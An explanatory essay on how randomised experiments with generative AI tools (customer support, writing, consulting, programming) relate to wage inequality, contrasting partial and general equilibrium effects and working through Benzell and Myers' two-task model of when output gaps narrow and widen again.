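# Automation experiments and inequality: partial and general equilibrium effects

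## Tasks, jobs and the two kinds of effect

In an automation experiment, researchers give a technology to some workers, leave others in the same job without it, and compare what the two groups produce. Economists have run a growing number of these studies, most recently with generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request). They often sort workers by earlier performance to see whether the weaker or the stronger ones gain more. Many readers treat the result as a forecast of how the technology will affect wage inequality. Judging that forecast requires separating what workers produce from what they earn, and a tool's effect when a few workers have it from its effect when everybody does.

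*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a chat assistant that made new customer support agents much faster but barely sped up experienced ones. These results alone don't show how such assistants would affect pay across the country.

Suppose a tool lets a new agent resolve three customer problems an hour instead of two, while a veteran resolves four with or without it. An employer that sends 1,200 problems a day to its new agents now needs 400 hours of their work instead of 600, so it may let some of them go. Or it may hire more new agents, because they are now better value, and stop paying extra for veterans. Support could also become so cheap that the firm offers much more of it and everyone keeps their hours. All of these outcomes fit the same experimental result, but they have quite different consequences for wages. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors warn that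 their study cannot show what such tools do to employment or pay in the economy as a whole, and their data contain no information on wages.

### Tasks, skills and occupations

A *task* is one unit of work, such as drafting a letter or reconciling a bank statement. A *skill* is a capability that a worker brings to tasks, such as clear writing or patience with angry customers. A worker who loses a task to a machine can keep the skill but may lose the pay that went with it.

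Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, and Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, define an *occupation* as a bundle of tasks. Autor and Thompson add that each worker in an occupation must perform every task in the bundle that has not been automated. They use expense claims to show why tasks stay bundled. No profession specialises in keeping other people's receipts, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for. Bundling affects pay because someone who can do nine of an occupation's ten tasks still cannot enter it if they cannot do the tenth.

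Technology can change a task in more than one way. *Automation* means that the machine does the task; *augmentation* means that the machine helps a worker do it. Althoff and Reichardt add *simplification*, a fall in the skill that a task requires, and they fit all of these into one formula. A worker's output in a task is

ℓ × γ × f(h, r)

where ℓ is the share of working time spent on the task, γ is the productivity of human labour in it, and f(h, r) measures how well the worker's skills h match the task's requirements r. Augmentation raises γ, which multiplies everybody's output in that task by the same factor. Simplification lowers r, which helps most the people whose skills fell short. Automation puts the task within reach of capital (equipment or software), and since Althoff and Reichardt assume that capital is then the cheaper way to do it, workers stop doing the task and spend their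 time on the rest of the bundle. In this vocabulary, a tool that speeds up novices and does little for veterans is mostly a case of simplification.

The term "automation experiment" uses "automation" more loosely than this. In the customer-support study, the agents stayed in charge of each conversation and could ignore or edit the assistant's suggestions, which most people would call augmentation. In the theory of these experiments in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025), a worker hands a task to the technology whenever the technology is better at it and does the other tasks themselves. This automates the task and augments the worker at the same time. The label is therefore little guide to who gains, which depends on whether the worker keeps the job and what it then pays.

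Augmentation does not guarantee higher wages either. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) uses the example of a better drill, which makes workers more productive only at drilling. If builders want roughly as many holes as before, they need fewer hours of drilling, and drillers' wages can fall. Wages are most likely to fall where demand is inelastic, meaning that a one per cent fall in price raises purchases by less than one per cent.

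### Three things called inequality

When experimenters report that a tool "reduced inequality", they nearly always mean that it reduced the *output gap*, the difference in output between initially stronger and initially weaker workers in the same job. Benzell and Myers write this gap as Δ = Y_H − Y_L, where Y_H is the output of the workers who produced more before the technology arrived and Y_L is the output of those who produced less. With the invented numbers above, Δ falls from two problems an hour to one.

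*Wage inequality within an occupation* is the spread of pay among people who hold the same kind of job. How it changes with the output gap depends on how employers pay. If every agent earns the same hourly wage, the output gap can halve without changing anyone's pay. If the firm pays a fixed sum for each problem solved, halving the output gap also halves the pay gap. If veterans earn a premium because they are hard to replace, the tool can eliminate that premium even when the veterans' own output does not change.

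Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* gives the example of a law firm, where a first-year associate drafts memos while a partner manages client relationships and develops legal strategy. An experiment that gives both of them the same memo to write can show which of them AI helps more with memo-writing, but the difference in their pay comes largely from work that only one of them does.

*Wage inequality across the workforce* is the spread of pay among workers in all occupations. One common measure is the 90–10 ratio, which is the wage of a worker who earns more than 90 per cent of the workforce divided by the wage of one who earns more than only 10 per cent. The spread depends heavily on pay differences between occupations, so it can widen while pay within an occupation converges. Suppose new support agents earn $16 an hour, veterans $24 and accountants $40. The tool then lets more people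 do support work, and pay settles at $17 for new agents and $19 for veterans. The gap within the occupation shrinks from $8 to $2. But if there are as many new agents as veterans, average support pay falls from $20 to $18, and the gap between that average and accountants' pay grows from $20 to $22.

Lichtinger describes another way the same divergence could arise. AI might greatly raise productivity in well-paid office work and barely affect low-paid service jobs. Every experiment inside an office could then show a narrowing output gap between its workers, even as inequality grew between office workers and the people who clean their offices.

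### Partial and general equilibrium

A market is in equilibrium when, at current prices and wages, nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. A new technology disturbs that state, and its effect depends on which of the resulting adjustments one counts. The *partial equilibrium effect* is its effect while wages, prices, the workers in each job and the tasks of each job stay the same. The *general equilibrium effect* is its effect after all of these have adjusted.

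The distinction is much older than AI, and tuition grants illustrate it well. Suppose a grant persuades one student to go to college. One more graduate does not change what employers pay, so the grant raises that student's pay after graduation by the full graduate premium (the extra pay that a degree brings). Now suppose the government offers the grant to everyone. Many more people graduate, employers no longer have to pay as much extra to hire a graduate, and the premium falls. Some students expect this and decide that college is not worth it.

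In *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998), Heckman, Lochner and Taber simulated a $500 increase in the tuition subsidy, funded by a tax, using a model of the United States economy of the mid-1980s. College attendance rose by 5.3 per cent when they held wages fixed (the partial equilibrium effect), but by only 0.46 per cent when they let wages respond (the general equilibrium effect).

The policy also affected people whose college decisions it did not change. In a simulation with a much larger subsidy of $5,000, wages rose for those who still did not go to college, because their kind of labour became scarcer, but higher taxes cancelled the gain. Those who would have gone to college anyway were paid less for their skills.

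These figures come from a model and depend on its assumptions, in particular that students foresee the fall in the premium. When Heckman and his co-authors assumed short-sighted students instead, the response in the first years was much closer to the partial equilibrium figure. A partial equilibrium effect may therefore be about right for a small programme, or for the period before people adjust their expectations, but it is a mistake to apply it to a programme that covers the whole country for decades. Acemoglu (2010), in *Theory, General Equilibrium, and Political Economy in Development Economics*, gives a similar warning about development policy, where researchers often work from data on individual households or firms.

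An AI tool resembles the grant in this respect. When only one support centre has it, the centre still pays the local wage for agents, which a single employer barely affects. When all support centres have it, the tool also changes that wage. General equilibrium shrank the effect in the tuition example, but it does not always do so. Benzell and Myers point out that, in the economy-wide research, technologies that reduce demand for a kind of labour in the short run often raise it in the long run, and vice versa.

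### What random assignment establishes

For the question they are designed to answer, the experiments are still about as good as evidence on cause and effect gets.

Each support agent has two possible outcomes in a given month: output with the tool, Y(1), and output without it, Y(0). The effect of the tool on that agent is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both, since the agent either has the tool that month or does not, so researchers compare different people. If agents volunteer for the tool, the volunteers may be keener agents who would have been faster anyway. The difference in average output between the groups is then the average effect of the tool on those who use it plus the difference in average Y(0) between the groups. Economists call the second term selection bias.

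A lottery removes it. In a randomised experiment, as Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, define it, the researcher controls who gets the treatment, and the assignment does not depend on any characteristic of the participants, whether anyone has observed that characteristic or not. Keen agents are as likely to end up in one group as in the other. The group without the tool therefore stands in for what the group with the tool would have done, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. To find the effect on the output gap, researchers make the same comparison twice, once among the initially stronger workers and once among the initially weaker, and subtract. In the invented example the tool adds nothing for veterans and one problem an hour for new agents, so it changes the gap by 0 − 1 = −1. (Where a lottery is impractical, researchers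 look for something that resembles one. The customer-support study relied on the firm's introducing the assistant to different agents at different times.)

A study has *internal validity* to the degree that the treatment caused the difference measured in the study. It has *external validity* to the degree that the result carries over to other people, places, versions of the treatment or outcomes. Athey and Imbens hold that randomisation does much to secure internal validity, except when participants affect one another. If agents given a tool clear the queue and leave their colleagues with less to do, those colleagues no longer show what would have happened without the tool. Randomisation gives no similar assurance of external validity. People who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, and a result from one firm may not hold in the next.

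The usual remedy is to repeat the experiment in many settings and see how much the answer varies. This helps a great deal with differences between people and firms, but less with the problem in the tuition example. If a hundred firms each ran an experiment too small to change the going wage, the average of the results would still be a partial equilibrium effect.

### Job switching and task recomposition

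Most of the studies at issue are *fixed-workforce experiments*, in which researchers give a technology to some of a set group of workers doing a set job and compare their output with that of the rest. Researchers keep the group and the job constant because otherwise they could not tell how much of the difference in output came from the tool. For example, the employer might hire more experienced people into the group with the tool halfway through, or stop giving that group billing questions. Benzell and Myers observe that this pursuit of internal validity rules out two adjustments in particular, workers changing jobs and employers changing the mix of tasks.

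*Job switching*, or worker reallocation, means that workers move between occupations or employers, or enter or leave work. Autor and Thompson treat the expertise a job requires as both a source of output and a barrier to entry. Experts can also do easier work, but people without the expertise cannot do the expert's job. A tool that lets beginners handle support calls competently lowers this barrier, so people who would never have applied can now do the job. Their arrival tends to push down its wage, including for veterans. Experimenters cannot observe these new workers because none of them worked at the firm when the study began.

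*Task recomposition* is a change in which tasks make up a job, or in the time that each takes. Suppose that the chat assistant becomes good enough to reset passwords without help. The firm gives it the resets and leaves its agents with disputed bills and angry callers. The veteran who gained nothing from the assistant in the experiment may be the firm's best agent at calming angry callers, which is now most of the job. Part of the beginner's large gain came from resets, which agents no longer handle. Recomposition also affects job switching, because a job handling disputes attracts and excludes different applicants than a job resetting passwords.

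## How the experiments are built and what they found

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang report a fixed-workforce experiment that they ran online in January and February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the time, ChatGPT used the language model GPT-3.5.

The participants were 453 college-educated professionals recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for paid surveys. They worked as marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, managers and human resources staff. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email, and each task took 20 to 30 minutes. The first task was a baseline, completed before ChatGPT was introduced. Half the participants were then randomly assigned to register for ChatGPT and told they could use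 it on the second, main task. The other half had to register for Overleaf, a text editor that hardly any of them went on to use, so that both groups had the same inconvenience of signing up. Three experienced professionals from the writer's occupation graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing who had access to ChatGPT.

On the main task the control group took 27 minutes on average. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, and its grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher. (The standard deviation measures how far individual results typically lie from the average. A gain of 0.45 would lift a middling participant above about two thirds of the control group.)

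The last step split this result by baseline grade. People with low baseline grades gained one to two points, while people with high baseline grades kept their grades. Both groups saved about ten minutes. ChatGPT therefore narrowed the gap in quality but barely changed the gap in speed.

The split by baseline grade needs a control group as much as the average does. Somebody who writes a poor press release on a bad day will probably do better next time without any help, and a group of low scorers contains many such people. The weak would therefore seem to catch up even if ChatGPT did nothing. To account for this, Noy and Zhang compared how well the baseline grade predicted the main grade in each group. The correlation (1 if the ranking carries over perfectly, 0 if it does not carry over at all) was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, and they can attribute that drop to the tool.

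Most of that drop probably occurred because participants submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing. A third of the treated participants said they had submitted it unedited. Those who edited typically spent only a few minutes on it, and their changes did not improve their grades. On average, the texts that participants produced with ChatGPT scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output. If a good writer and a poor writer both hand in a press release written by ChatGPT, they will get similar grades. The output gap does narrow, but this result tells us little about how much the poor writer has improved.

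### What each fixed element rules out

Experimenters try to hold the workers, tasks, pay and duration fixed, and each of these controls rules out a different alternative explanation for the result.

Take the workers first. Selection bias was a real problem in the customer-support study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents who later received the assistant were already resolving 2.0 chats an hour, while agents who never received it resolved 1.7. With the assistant, the figure was 2.5. Comparing 2.5 with 1.7 would credit the tool with a difference that partly existed before it arrived. They estimated this equation instead:

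y_it = δ_t + α_i + β·AI_it + γ·X_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the output of agent i in month t, and AI_it equals 1 if the agent had the assistant that month and 0 otherwise. α_i accounts for everything about an agent that stays the same over time, such as talent, and δ_t for whatever affects all agents in a given month, such as tax season. X_it is the agent's months of experience, and ε_it is everything left over. The coefficient β is the effect of the assistant, provided that agents with and without it would otherwise have followed the same trend. The estimated effect is 0.47 extra chats an hour when the regression allows only for month and location. It falls to 0.30, which is still a 15 per cent gain, when the regression compares each agent with their own earlier record and allows for experience.

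Giving participants a fixed set of tasks stops those with a tool from shifting towards work that the tool does well, which would raise their output partly by changing the work. It also rules out the possibility that veterans gain less only because they get the hardest cases. At the support firm, each chat from a small business went to whichever agent was free, regardless of difficulty, so strong and weak agents faced much the same mix of cases.

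Noy and Zhang set participants' pay and varied it to test whether people finished faster because they had no reason to aim for better work. Some participants earned a dollar for each grade point, while others earned a further three dollars for a grade of 6 or 7. The results were almost identical. Pay at the support firm was harder to control. Managers there estimated that bonuses for hitting targets made up 20 to 40 per cent of an agent's pay, and they thought the assistant had probably raised those bonuses, at least until the firm raised the targets. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from agents trying harder for a bonus that was now within reach.

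Time spent can affect grades, because people who spend longer on a text tend to write a better one. Noy and Zhang required a fifth of their participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, with or without ChatGPT. In this smaller group, ChatGPT raised grades by 0.33 standard deviations, which is close to the main result, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

An hour-long experiment cannot show what workers learn over time, however. The support study ran for months, and the assistant sometimes crashed. During these outages, agents who had used it for a while still finished chats faster than they had before getting it, and the gain grew with months of use. The gain appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Outages were rare and the estimates are noisy, but the results suggest that agents learned something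 from the assistant.

### From set tasks to ordinary work

Researchers control these things to different degrees, and they have the most control when they write the task themselves. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) did this in Argentina between September and November 2025 for *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* Their 1,174 participants, aged 25 to 45, received a fictional email from a boss about a problem at, for example, a cafeteria. They had to work out the cause from a short report, a chart and a table, and reply with a solution. Half of them had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

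Firms tend to hire people of similar education for the same job, so experiments inside firms say little about gaps between education groups. Cruces and colleagues recruited outside firms for this reason, and compared people with little or no education after high school with people who had completed at least half of a further degree. They estimated

Y = β₀ + β₁·High + β₂·AI + β₃·(High × AI) + ε

where Y is the score, High equals 1 for the better-educated group and AI equals 1 for people with access to the assistant. β₁ is the gap between the groups without AI, β₂ is the effect of AI on the less educated, and β₃ is the change in the gap. They measured all of these in standard deviations of the less educated control group's scores. The gap without AI was 0.548. Access to AI raised scores by 1.242 among the less educated and by 0.834 among the better educated, so β₃ was −0.408. That leaves a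 gap of about 0.14, a quarter of what it was.

Without AI, participants then answered questions that tested their understanding of the problem they had just solved. Less educated participants who had used AI did slightly better than those who had not, by 0.171 standard deviations, a much smaller gain than in their emails. They still trailed better-educated AI users by 0.200 standard deviations.

The largest experiment on consultants used real employees and realistic but invented work. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes how Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. After a baseline task, a lottery put each consultant in one of three groups, which worked without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing instructions for it. Some consultants had to develop and launch a new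 product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of the subtasks, worked about 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated about 32 per cent higher. Consultants in the lower half at baseline improved by 31 per cent, and those in the upper half by 11 per cent. (The working paper of 2023 gave 43 and 17 per cent, and many later articles still quote those numbers.)

Other consultants had to solve a brand strategy case that included an important clue in interview notes, which GPT-4 tended to misread. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of them got the answer right, compared with 70.6 per cent with GPT-4 and 60 per cent with GPT-4 and the guide. Within the same consultancy, the same model therefore helped a lot or did considerable harm depending on which task the researchers had chosen. Any experiment with set tasks has this weakness. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that they set short, self-contained,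 fairly generic writing tasks, which suit ChatGPT unusually well. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT at work said that it was not useful in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their company or customers.

Gains of 31 and 11 per cent can narrow the gap between workers in percentage terms while widening it in units of output. If a weak worker who produces 2 units gains 31 per cent and a strong one who produces 6 gains 11 per cent, they reach 2.62 and 6.66, and the gap grows from 4 units to 4.04. In the customer-support result the gap narrowed on both measures, since the least skilled fifth of agents gained half a chat an hour, or 36 per cent, and the most skilled fifth gained nothing measurable.

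That study is one step closer to ordinary work, because the agents were answering real customers. The assistant was built on GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, and the firm introduced it mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Colleagues in the same office received it months apart because the budget was limited, only two trainers could run the three-hour introductions, and managers spread each team over different sessions to keep the service running. The average share of a team with access rose from 5 per cent in October 2020 to 70 per cent in January 2021. Managers chose who went first instead of assigning access by lottery, so they could have favoured some agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by using the date on which the first member of each team gained access, and the effect did not shrink.

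After two months, new agents with the assistant performed as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six months. They were also less likely to quit. Among agents with under six months' experience, about 25 per cent would normally leave in the period measured, and the assistant was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points. This finding is less certain than the one on output, because an agent leaves only once, so the researchers could not compare the same agent's departures before and after, and because the firm may have favoured people it expected to stay. But it does show that even a "fixed" workforce changes over a few months in a real firm, since the mix of skills shifts when beginners stay longer.

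More recent field experiments let workers use a tool more or less as they like. Cui and colleagues combined three of them, covering 4,867 software developers. Cruces and colleagues report that access to an AI coding assistant raised completed tasks by 26 per cent in these trials, and by more among less experienced developers. In a field experiment in customer service at the online retailer Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that agents with AI replied faster and wrote a larger share of the messages, while customers had to contribute less.

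### Where stronger workers gained more

Benzell and Myers list ten recent studies of this kind. The output gap narrowed in seven of them and widened in the other three, all randomised. Among these three, Kim and colleagues studied investment analysis, Roldán-Monés studied a university debating competition, and Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant for business advice.

In the Kenyan experiment, the assistant had no significant average effect on revenue or profit. But as Cruces and colleagues summarise it, the assistant helped entrepreneurs who had been doing well beforehand and hurt those who had been doing badly. In the writing experiment, a participant who pasted in ChatGPT's answer got a good grade. An entrepreneur has to decide which problem to ask about, whether the advice suits the business and how to carry it out, and nobody grades the answer before it costs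 money.

Debaters also have to pick out what is useful and fit it to their opponent's case, and the more able ones seem to have been better at getting value from the AI. There was a slight sign of this in Argentina too, where better-educated participants tended to give the assistant clearer and more structured instructions, which may help explain why some of the gap remained.

Studies of programming disagree about who gains more from AI. Less experienced developers gained more in the trials that Cui and colleagues ran, while Daniotti and colleagues, who used data on more than 160,000 developers, found the gains concentrated among experienced ones. These findings do not fit neatly with the idea that AI helps weaker workers with simple work and stronger workers with complex work. The developers in the second study decided for themselves whether and how to use AI, so the results may differ because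 of who used it and for what. Benzell and Myers instead attribute the mixed results to how workers' skills correlate across tasks and how capable the tool is relative to the workers.

### When participants choose

When participants have more freedom, the result depends more on how they use it. The clearest example is a set of studies of experienced open-source developers by METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems. The studies were unusual because the developers brought their own tasks. They listed each task before starting, and a lottery decided whether they could use AI on it. In the first study, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of 2 to 39 per cent longer.

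METR (2026) began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that carry out a programming task largely by themselves. Ten of the 57 developers had been in the first study. This time AI seemed to save time, with tasks taking 18 per cent less time for the returning developers and 4 per cent less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR believes that the true saving was probably larger and that the design could no longer measure it.

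By then many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to join. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could cut from twenty hours to two.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours and the other two to one hour, which saves 26 per cent of the total time. If the developer keeps the two tasks on which AI helps most out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 8 hours out of 80, or 10 per cent.

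In this example the lottery still gives the right answer for the eight tasks the developer submitted, but those tasks are no longer typical of the developer's work. Dropping out after the lottery is more damaging, because the two groups are then no longer comparable. METR also found that some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the slowest jobs when they cannot use AI, work without AI looks faster than it is, and AI looks less useful.

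METR did not compare weaker with stronger developers. Such a comparison would suffer more from the same problem, because the keenest users may be more common in one group than in the other. For example, if the best developers are the most reluctant to work without their agents, their gains will be missing from the data, and the tool will appear to narrow the gap between the groups when it may be widening it.

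Researchers can adjust for dropouts when they know how many there were. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, 6 per cent of the control group dropped out, compared with 11 per cent of the ChatGPT group. If mostly weak writers gave up when they had to register for ChatGPT, the remaining ChatGPT users would be better writers to begin with. Noy and Zhang compared each person's main grade with their own baseline grade, which removes much of this difference. They also calculated Lee bounds, which discard people from the group that lost fewer. The extra dropouts in the ChatGPT group equal about 5 per cent of the people who remained in the control group, so the researcher measures the effect once without the best 5 per cent of the control group and once without the worst 5 per cent. The true effect lies between the two results if extra dropouts are the only problem and the tool did not persuade anyone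 to stay who would otherwise have left. Noy and Zhang's conclusions held up under this test. In Argentina, only 65 per cent of the people who started the experiment finished it, but the share was nearly the same with AI (64 per cent) and without it (66 per cent).

People in the control group can also use AI secretly. Noy and Zhang estimate that 10 to 20 per cent of theirs did. Cruces and colleagues told participants not to leave the page, recorded who did and looked for sudden jumps in the length of the text. They suspected 13 per cent of using AI. Both teams still compared participants by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used AI. This keeps the groups comparable but understates the effect of using AI. In Argentina, access raised AI use by about 70 percentage points in both education groups, so the understatement is similar for both and should not distort the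 comparison between them much. Hidden use that differed by education could distort it more.

METR is considering several changes to the study, each with a drawback. Setting the same task for everyone would stop developers from holding tasks back, but the study would lose the ordinary work that made it informative. Randomly assigning each developer to have AI for all tasks or none would reduce the selection of tasks, but even more developers would refuse to take part, and the estimates would be less precise. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules.

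### When there is no worker holding the tool

METR also ran into a problem that better recruitment would not solve. Some developers could not say how long a task had taken them because they had started an agent on it and worked on something else while they waited. The experiments described so far compare workers with and without a tool, and that comparison becomes awkward when the tool does most of the work.

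In the *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues had AI agents work alone on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent managed this on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, and that its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21 per cent.

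The index doesn't compare weaker and stronger workers, so it has no output gap to report. It measures how often a client could have had the project done without a human worker. Lichtinger points out that an experiment that gives workers a tool cannot capture a firm's decision to stop assigning the task to people. If an agent can do the whole project, it matters much less whether the same technology would have helped a beginner more than an expert.

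With a score of 41 per cent, the agent still fell short on most projects. A client does not know in advance which ones those will be, so somebody has to check the work. The consultants who followed GPT-4 to the wrong answer on the brand strategy case failed to check it, even though they were experienced professionals with a bonus at stake.

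## Why a narrowing gap between workers can widen again

The consultants in the brand strategy case handed part of the work to GPT-4, so their results depended on how well they did the remaining part, judging its answer. Benzell and Myers build their theory of automation experiments on this split between what the machine does and what the worker still does. They conclude that a tool that narrows the output gap between workers today may widen it once the tool improves, even if the workers and the job stay the same. In the summary of their first version, from October 2025, they wrote that inequality may fall and then rise, or do the reverse. In the revised version of January 2026, they emphasize that it falls and then rises in many of the cases they study.

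### A job with two tasks

Suppose a support job consists of two tasks, finding the fix for a customer's problem (task 1) and dealing with the customer (task 2). Each worker has a skill in each task, L₁ and L₂, and the technology has a capability, A, in the task it can do. Workers hand over that task if A is higher than their own skill and otherwise do it themselves. The quality of the work on task 1, x₁, is therefore the larger of L₁ and A if the technology can do task 1, and L₁ if it can't. The quality of the work on task 2, x₂, is determined in the same way.

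Output follows a CES function (short for constant elasticity of substitution), a standard way for economists to combine several inputs into one total. With equal weight on the two tasks it is

Y = (½·x₁^ρ + ½·x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the worker's output, and ρ (rho) sets how far strength in one task makes up for weakness in the other. At ρ = 1, output is the plain average of x₁ and x₂, so an agent who is dreadful with customers can make up for it entirely by being brilliant at finding fixes. The lower ρ gets, the less this works. At very negative values, output is close to whichever of x₁ and x₂ is smaller. As ρ approaches 0, the formula turns into

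Y = √(x₁ × x₂)

which is the Cobb-Douglas function. Benzell and Myers use it for most of their illustrations, and I is the easiest one to follow by hand.

Like a fixed-workforce experiment, the model describes a partial equilibrium effect.

### When one worker is better at both tasks

Suppose the strong worker has skills of 4 and 8 in two tasks, and the weak worker has skills of 1 and 2. These numbers are invented, but they have the structure that Benzell and Myers assume. The skills are positively correlated, because the worker who is better at one task is also better at the other. With Cobb-Douglas output, the strong worker produces √(4 × 8) = 5.66 and the weak worker √(1 × 2) = 1.41, so the gap is 4.24.

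Now suppose a technology can find fixes. When its capability is 2, the weak worker uses it and produces 2, while the strong worker, whose own skill is 4, ignores it. When its capability reaches 4, the weak worker produces 2.83 and the gap between the two workers has shrunk to 2.83. An experiment run before its capability passes 4 would find that the tool helps weak workers and does nothing for strong ones, much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in customer support.

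When the technology's capability rises above 4, the strong worker starts to use it too. Both workers then get the same fixes and differ only in dealing with customers, where the strong worker is four times as good. At a capability of 16, the strong worker produces √(16 × 8) = 11.31 and the weak worker √(16 × 2) = 5.66. The gap of 5.66 is wider than it was before the technology existed.

Once the tool's capability reaches 4, further improvements start to widen the gap between workers. But an experiment that compares workers with the tool to workers without it would still show a narrowing until capability reaches 9, where the gap is back to 4.24. Between 4 and 9, a comparison with last year's tool would instead show a widening.

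If the technology deals with customers instead of finding fixes, the gap follows the same pattern but at different levels of capability. It narrows until the capability reaches 8, the strong worker's skill in that task, then widens and returns to its original size at 18.

A firm that tracked its staff would get little warning that the gap was about to widen again. The gap shrinks by 0.59 as the tool's capability rises from 1 to 2, by 0.45 from 2 to 3, and by 0.38 from 3 to 4. Benzell and Myers point out that the change always slows before it reverses. But the slowing starts at the beginning, so it does not show how close the reversal is. A measure of how the tool compares with the best people in the job would show this, but most experiments do not report one.

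The original skill difference also affects when the gap starts to widen and how fast. If the strong worker had skills of 8 and 16 instead of 4 and 8, the gap would not start to widen until the capability passed 8, but it would then grow almost twice as fast. So the same technology can affect a team with mixed skills much more than a team of similar people.

### When each worker is better at one task

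Suppose instead that the strong worker has a skill of 4 at finding fixes and 1 at dealing with customers, while the weak worker has skills of 1 and 2. The two skills are then negatively correlated. Before automation, the strong worker produces 2 and the weak worker 1.41, a gap of 0.59.

If the technology finds fixes, it replaces the strong worker's advantage. At a capability of 2, the two workers produce the same amount. At 4, the worker who started behind produces 2.83 and the other still produces 2. At 16, they produce 5.66 and 4. The gap therefore closes and then widens again, with the worker who started behind now ahead.

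Benzell and Myers track this with two measures, which they call relative and absolute inequality, although neither is a ratio. The first is the output gap Δ, the initially stronger worker's output minus the other's, which falls from 0.59 to 0 and then turns negative. The second is the gap's absolute size, |Δ|, which falls to 0 and then rises again. At a capability of about 3.3, |Δ| is back to 0.59, but the two workers have swapped places. Researchers who compared only the spread of output with and without the tool would conclude that nothing had happened. To detect the swap, a study has to measure the same people before and after.

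If the technology deals with customers instead, the gap grows at every stage. The strong worker hands over that task as soon as the technology's capability exceeds 1, because it was that worker's weak point. At a capability of 2, the strong worker produces 2.83, while the weak worker has not yet gained and still produces 1.41. At 16, they produce 8 and 4.

The two cases have the same workers and the same job, and differ only in which task the machine took over. It is therefore hard to say that a technology helps weak or strong workers in general. The model can produce both the narrower and the wider gaps that experimenters have found, without assuming that the work was simple in one case and complex in the other.

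### When the machine does both tasks

Benzell and Myers also let two technologies improve at once, one for each task. In the first example, where skills are positively correlated, suppose the technology for finding fixes has reached a capability of 16 and the gap has widened to 5.66. A second technology then improves at dealing with customers. When its capability reaches a little over 3, the gap is back to its original size. At 8 the gap disappears, because the machines do both tasks at least as well as either worker.

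Noy and Zhang's writing experiment came close to this, with many participants submitting ChatGPT's text almost unchanged. If two tools improve unevenly, the gap between workers can persist or grow. Benzell and Myers conclude that balanced progress across tasks equalizes output fastest, especially when skills are negatively correlated, because different workers then need help with different tasks.

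They add that the model predicts complete equality only because its job has two tasks, both of which machines can do. If machines cannot do some task, workers will still differ at it, by an amount the model does not predict. For instance, someone who checks machine-written reports does neither of the original tasks but may still be much better or worse at checking than a colleague.

### Differences and ratios

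All the gaps so far are differences measured in units of output. Economists usually describe wage inequality with ratios, like the 90–10 ratio, and whether the gap widens again at all depends on which measure we use.

The table uses the first pair of workers again, one with skills of 4 and 8 and the other with skills of 1 and 2. It shows the gap between them for three values of ρ when task 1 is automated.

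| Strong versus weak worker | No automation | Capability 4 | Capability 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, ρ = −1 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 7.11 |
| Difference, ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4.24 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| Difference, ρ = ½ | 4.37 | 2.91 | 4.33 |
| Ratio, ρ = −1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Ratio, ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ratio, ρ = ½ | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |

In the Cobb-Douglas case the ratio falls from 4 to 2 and stays there however good the machine becomes, because once both workers use it, each improvement multiplies their outputs by the same factor. The difference between their outputs still grows, but only as the difference between two salaries grows when both double. Benzell and Myers mention a measure that behaves like the ratio, the coefficient of variation, which for two workers is |Δ| divided by the sum of their outputs. In this example it drops from 0.60 to 0.33 and stays there. Someone who thinks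 of inequality in proportional terms could reasonably conclude from the main illustration in their paper that inequality fell once and then stopped changing.

The proportional gap widens again if the tasks are stronger complements, meaning that a weakness in one is harder to make up for in the other. At ρ = −1, the ratio falls from 4 to 2, rises back to 3, and approaches 4 as the machine improves further. By then the weak worker has excellent fixes, but their poor handling of customers limits their output. At ρ = ½, the excellent fixes instead make up for almost everything else, and the ratio drifts towards 1.

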